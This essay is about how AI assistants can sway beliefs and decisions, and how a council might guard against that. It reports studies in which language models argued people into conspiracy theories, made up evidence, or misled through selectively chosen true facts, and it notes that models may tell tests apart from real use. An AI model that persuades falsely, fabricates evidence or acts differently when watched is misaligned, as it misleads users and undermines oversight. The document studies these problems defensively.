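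Asking an AI system to argue for both options makes sense when both are defensible. On a question of fact, it could mislead people, because the system can make a convincing case for something false.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then talked with a language model instructed to argue for or against the theory. The researchers later checked the theories and classified 91% as false.

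The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. When the model argued for a conspiracy theory, participants' belief in it rose by 13.6 points, and when it argued against one, belief fell by 12.1. The standard version of GPT-4o had similar effects in the second experiment, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. Participants in both experiments rated the two kinds of conversation as about equally unbiased, and they rated the arguments for conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them.

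The true side was somewhat more persuasive. In the first experiment, arguing against a theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguing for one moved only 7% that far. But the officer couldn't rely on that advantage if she asked for the best case that a heater costs $8,000 and the best case that it costs $3,600. She might settle on a figure halfway between them because both cases sounded reasonable. For a question like this, she should ask what evidence would show which figure is right, and then look for it.

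### Accurate statements and misleading answers

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Conversations in which the model argued for a conspiracy theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while those in which it argued against one still lowered belief by 11.0 points. When the model argued for a theory, the share of its main factual claims that were false fell from 23% to 6%. In about 15% of the conversations, the model didn't argue for the theory as instructed, and often ended up arguing against it.

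This is an unusually good result because the instruction weakened false persuasion and left true persuasion nearly intact. It also took little effort to add. However, the researchers put the instruction in the system prompt, which the officer doesn't control. She can type the same request herself, but it might have less effect if the operator's instructions conflict with it.

A model's influence on beliefs also depends on its developer's choices. In the fourth experiment, the researchers allowed four newer models to invent evidence. When asked to argue for conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 14.0 because it usually argued against the theory.

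Even an accurate model can create a false impression by choosing which true facts to mention, which is sometimes called *paltering*. In Costello and colleagues' experiment with the accuracy instruction, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in the conspiracy theory by 5.1 points. An assistant could palter with the $8,000 figure while following an accuracy instruction perfectly.

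To find what is missing, the officer has to open the pages the assistant cites. The full study would have told her about the old wiring. Citations also need checking because AI answers can have more ordinary problems. The Strategist's *Protecting truth in the era of AI mediation*, an opinion article, cites a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC of 3,000 AI answers about the news, which found significant problems in 45% of the answers and at least some problem in about 81%. These figures don't show how often readers who open the cited pages discover the problems, or whether they then change their minds.

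The officer also needs a source that the assistant didn't choose and that doesn't share its data, which may rule out a second AI model. She could ask three installers and the council's engineers about the same house. An installer may want to sell her an expensive job, but he probably didn't take his price from the trade association's study.

Questions that make people stop and think can also help, though some work better than others. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compared several such prompts for people using AI plans and drafts in writing tasks. People accepted faulty AI output least often after a prompt about the plan's assumptions and most often after "what if" questions. The other differences between groups were too small to be clear. Having the AI system explain its advice doesn't solve the problem alone, according to research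 reviewed in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026).

### Recording and correcting a change of mind

After using the assistant, the officer can add a line about what changed her estimate. If she writes "The assistant said $8,000", she has a reason to keep looking, whereas "The study found $8,000 for houses that need rewiring" would show that she understood the figure and could defend it. *Everything but the Software* (2026) argues that an approval alone doesn't show that anyone considered the alternatives independently. It proposes recording the alternatives and a person's reasons before they accept an agent's recommendation, but acknowledges that this is untested.

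She can measure the change with the *weight of advice*, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes. It is the distance she moved divided by the distance between her first estimate and the advice. If she first wrote $5,000, the assistant said $8,000 and she finally wrote $7,400, the weight is 2,400/3,000, or 0.8. People usually move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, according to research cited by Marcoccia and colleagues.

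A weight of 0.8 isn't necessarily a mistake. If her first estimate was a guess and the assistant found good evidence, she should have moved most of the way. The measure would also count the effect of any letters she read between estimates as the assistant's influence. It is most useful over many pieces of advice, when a council could check whether officers move as far towards bad figures as towards good ones.

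A person who later discovers a mistake should correct the specific claim. In the first two of Costello and colleagues' experiments, some participants talked with a model that tried to raise their belief. They later learned that it had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, ending below its starting level in both.

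This worked far better than telling people afterwards that their writing assistant had been biased, probably because the rebuttals gave people something to replace the false claims with. The topics also differed, since a conspiracy theory can be false in a way that an opinion about the death penalty can't. The corrections came immediately, so they don't show what would happen to someone who had believed a claim for months.

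If the officer learns about the wiring after the councillors have read her advice, she should send them the full range, explain which houses face the highest cost, and identify the sentence that was misleading. They would learn little from a note saying that she used AI.

### A procedure for the council

The council should start by logging AI use automatically, because a procedure that depends on each officer's care will fail on busy days. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) examined donated chat histories and found that the donors underestimated how often they asked AI for judgements on personal questions. Council staff may remember their use better, but with a log they wouldn't have to. The log should include the prompts and answers, the pages retrieved, the model's version, and the officer's first estimate.

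The council could then have one person gather the evidence and another decide what to recommend. It can't assume that senior staff will resist an assistant's influence on their own. IT之家 reports that neither research experience nor education reliably reduced this influence in Anthropic's trial.

*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) offers some evidence from a security operations centre, which watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Analysts there made the decisions, using an AI companion to gather evidence about alerts. When the companion gave no firm verdict, they generally kept its work and reached their own. Of 40 alerts it marked uncertain, analysts closed 26 as harmless and left 12 uncertain. The council could likewise ask its assistant for evidence without a recommendation.

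These alerts weren't chosen at random, so the companion may have been uncertain about the ones where people could add the most. The analysts also reused nearly all of the companion's text, even when they rejected its recommendation. A summary can steer a decision without recommending anything, as the early choices did in Anthropic's trial. The person who gathers evidence for the council should therefore pass on the full range of costs and the main alternatives, not just one number.

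The officer can treat the letters similarly, listing the different reasons they give and checking each one instead of just reporting that 5,000 oppose the rule. The 400 letters with the same paragraph would count as one argument. If that argument is that a heater costs $8,000, she would find that this applies to houses with old wiring and then check how many there are. If council records suggest one in eight, the councillors could consider helping those households, an option they would not have seen from a count of letters.

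But the number of people who hold a view still matters in a democracy. A hundred residents who say they can't afford a heater tell the council more than one does, even if they all give the same reason. The council could best learn how common a view is by surveying residents chosen at random, because a campaign can't decide who gets asked. Even if the council weighs arguments, a campaign could use AI to produce hundreds of different ones, so the council would need to group those that rest on the same claim and check the claims that could change its decision.

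Whoever reviews the advice shouldn't use the model that helped draft it. As a hypothetical example, suppose the assistant omits an important condition from 20% of its drafts. A reviewer who overlooks 30% of those omissions would let through 6% of all drafts with the condition missing. If the same model reviews the drafts and overlooks 80% of the omissions because it repeats its mistake, 16% would get through. According to IT之家, the researchers behind Anthropic's trial warned that relying on one model could make safety reviews less independent. A different model may share some of these weaknesses, so at least one reviewer should read the original sources.

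Finally, the council should repeat its slant tests whenever the model or the operator's instructions change. The officer's first test, with 12 pairs of prompts, had a standard error of $134. If a second test is equally precise and uses new wordings, the difference between the two results has a standard error of 134 × √2, or about $190. She could then reliably detect a change of about $400 or more. Reusing the old wordings would probably make the comparison more precise, but she should add some new ones in case the slant now appears in prompts the old ones don't cover.

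Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If she tests once a month at the usual 5% threshold and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. She should repeat the test after a surprising result before calling the software company. Bengio and colleagues write that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so she should copy some of her test prompts from genuine requests.

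Staff also need to be able to write that they don't know. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants for accuracy, the participants asked AI for advice less often and gave more correct answers, but the payments restored only part of their willingness to decline a question. A council could encourage staff to admit what they don't know by accepting "unknown" in its cost tables and later comparing estimates with what residents paid.

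### Disclosure and loyalty

Developers and operators can remove problems that no officer could find. Publishing system prompts is the easiest reform to defend. X and xAI had released Grok's instructions, so outsiders could trace slants in its answers to those instructions. Most users will never read a system prompt, but they can benefit if a few researchers do.

Operators have reasons to object to publishing their prompts, which may contain trade secrets or details that help people get round safeguards. A published prompt may also be out of date. Lawmakers could let operators withhold sensitive passages from the public while giving auditors the complete text and a history of changes. They could also require operators to publish any instruction that favours a product, a person or a political position, since a company has little good reason to keep that secret from its users.

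Disclosing sponsorship matters for the same reason, but a label isn't enough when half the users overlook it. A stronger rule would keep advertisers' money from affecting the answer and put advertisements outside it. That rule still wouldn't cover sponsored studies that an assistant finds on the web. In the officer's case, a useful disclosure would have appeared beside the figure, named appliance makers as the study's funders, and included the full range.

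Some legal scholars would go further and give AI companies a *duty of loyalty*, which would forbid them to put their own interests ahead of their users'. Lawyers and trustees already have such duties. Jack Balkin of Yale Law School proposed similar duties for online companies that collect personal data, and called these companies "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that a company can't easily be loyal to users when its directors must also serve shareholders who profit from advertising.

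The conflict is real, but it seems a better argument for clear prohibitions than for having no duty. A law could forbid an assistant to favour a product because its maker paid, without requiring a court to decide what complete loyalty would mean. The law would also have to define who the user is. The council pays for the officer's assistant, she types the questions, and a bad answer could harm residents. An assistant loyal only to her wishes might tell her what she wanted to hear.

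Users can't enforce such a duty by noticing when an assistant serves them badly. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes an experiment in which AI agents made deals on people's behalf. People with a weaker model got worse prices than people with a stronger one, but the two groups rated the fairness of their deals almost the same, at 4.06 and 4.05 respectively. Nothing suggests the weaker agents were disloyal. But if people don't notice worse prices, they probably won't notice a small favour to an advertiser either, so somebody else will have to test for it.

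### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already bans some manipulation. The ban has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It is much narrower than a general ban on hidden influence, because four conditions must all hold:

1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
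2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. This causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to other people.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, but still requires distorted behaviour and significant harm. The Act's introductory text states that lawful advertising isn't manipulative in itself and that a company need not have intended the harm.

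Suppose the officer's council were in the EU and somebody complained about the $8,000 figure. The trade association's website isn't an AI system, so quoting the top of the range there would fall outside this ban. The assistant is an AI system, but it repeated a real figure it found in campaign pages, which would be hard to call a purposefully deceptive technique. The case would be stronger if the operator had taken money from appliance makers and instructed the assistant to hide the lower estimates.

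Even then, the complainant would have to show what the officer would have written otherwise. The officer had read the same figure in the letters, so she might have used it anyway. For harm to occur, the councillors would also have to reject the rule, and residents would have to breathe worse air as a result. The Act covers harm to other people, but the company could dispute each of these steps.

Causation can be hard to prove even with excellent data. Suppose 5% of users buy an expensive heater after talking to a neutral assistant, and 8% do after talking to a manipulative one. If the manipulation never discourages anyone from buying, it caused 3 of every 8 purchases in the second group, so the chance that it caused any one buyer's purchase is 37.5%. A court that asks whether the manipulation more likely than not caused the purchase would have to answer no for every buyer. But among 100,000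 users of the manipulative assistant, about 3,000 would have bought a heater because of the manipulation.

The Act mentions groups as well as individuals, so a regulator might be able to rely on this kind of evidence. To get it, the regulator would need the operator's instructions and either records of a randomised test or the means to run one. Requirements to keep logs and disclose instructions would therefore make the ban easier to enforce, while a labelling rule would reveal only that people were talking to AI. The regulator would still have to argue that an overpriced heater is significant harm.

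### What protection costs

All these measures take time. If a council produces 600 pieces of advice a year and the full procedure adds an hour to each, it will need 600 more hours, about a third of a full-time job. According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that teams decide which decisions need independent judgement and set aside time for those. The council could use the full procedure for the 60 decisions that councillors vote on, which would take 60 hours, and keep only a log for the rest.

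Refusing to use AI at all could make people less accurate as well as slower. In an experiment in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered questions, read an AI analysis and could then revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, even though some changed correct answers to wrong ones and some said they had deferred to the analysis because it seemed expert. The experiment didn't compare this order with reading the analysis first, so it doesn't show that answering first protected people.

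Logs may contain residents' names and health details, or an officer's half-formed doubts about a colleague's proposal. If managers use them to judge performance, staff will have a reason to take awkward questions to an assistant on their own phones, where nobody can investigate its influence. The council should limit who can read the logs, keep them out of staff appraisals, and delete them once the period for challenging a decision has passed. Deleting them would remove some evidence of slow changes, but the council could keep the slant tests, which needn't contain personal data.

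Distrust takes little effort, so its harms are easy to overlook. Suppose 90 of every 100 claims an assistant makes are sound and 10 are misleading. An officer who ignores half of the claims at random will avoid 5 misleading ones and lose 45 sound ones. She would do better to accept the claims that can't affect her advice and check the few that can.

Distrust can also spread to every other source. The Strategist describes people who post Grok's answers as proof when they agree and accuse it of bias when they don't. It also describes influencers who treat an expert's qualifications as evidence of prejudice. People who reason this way are hard to manipulate or correct with evidence. DiGiuseppe and Robison found an early sign of the same problem. Their strongest warning made people less willing to let AI challenge their opinions again, even though the AI they had just argued with had been told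 to persuade them truthfully.
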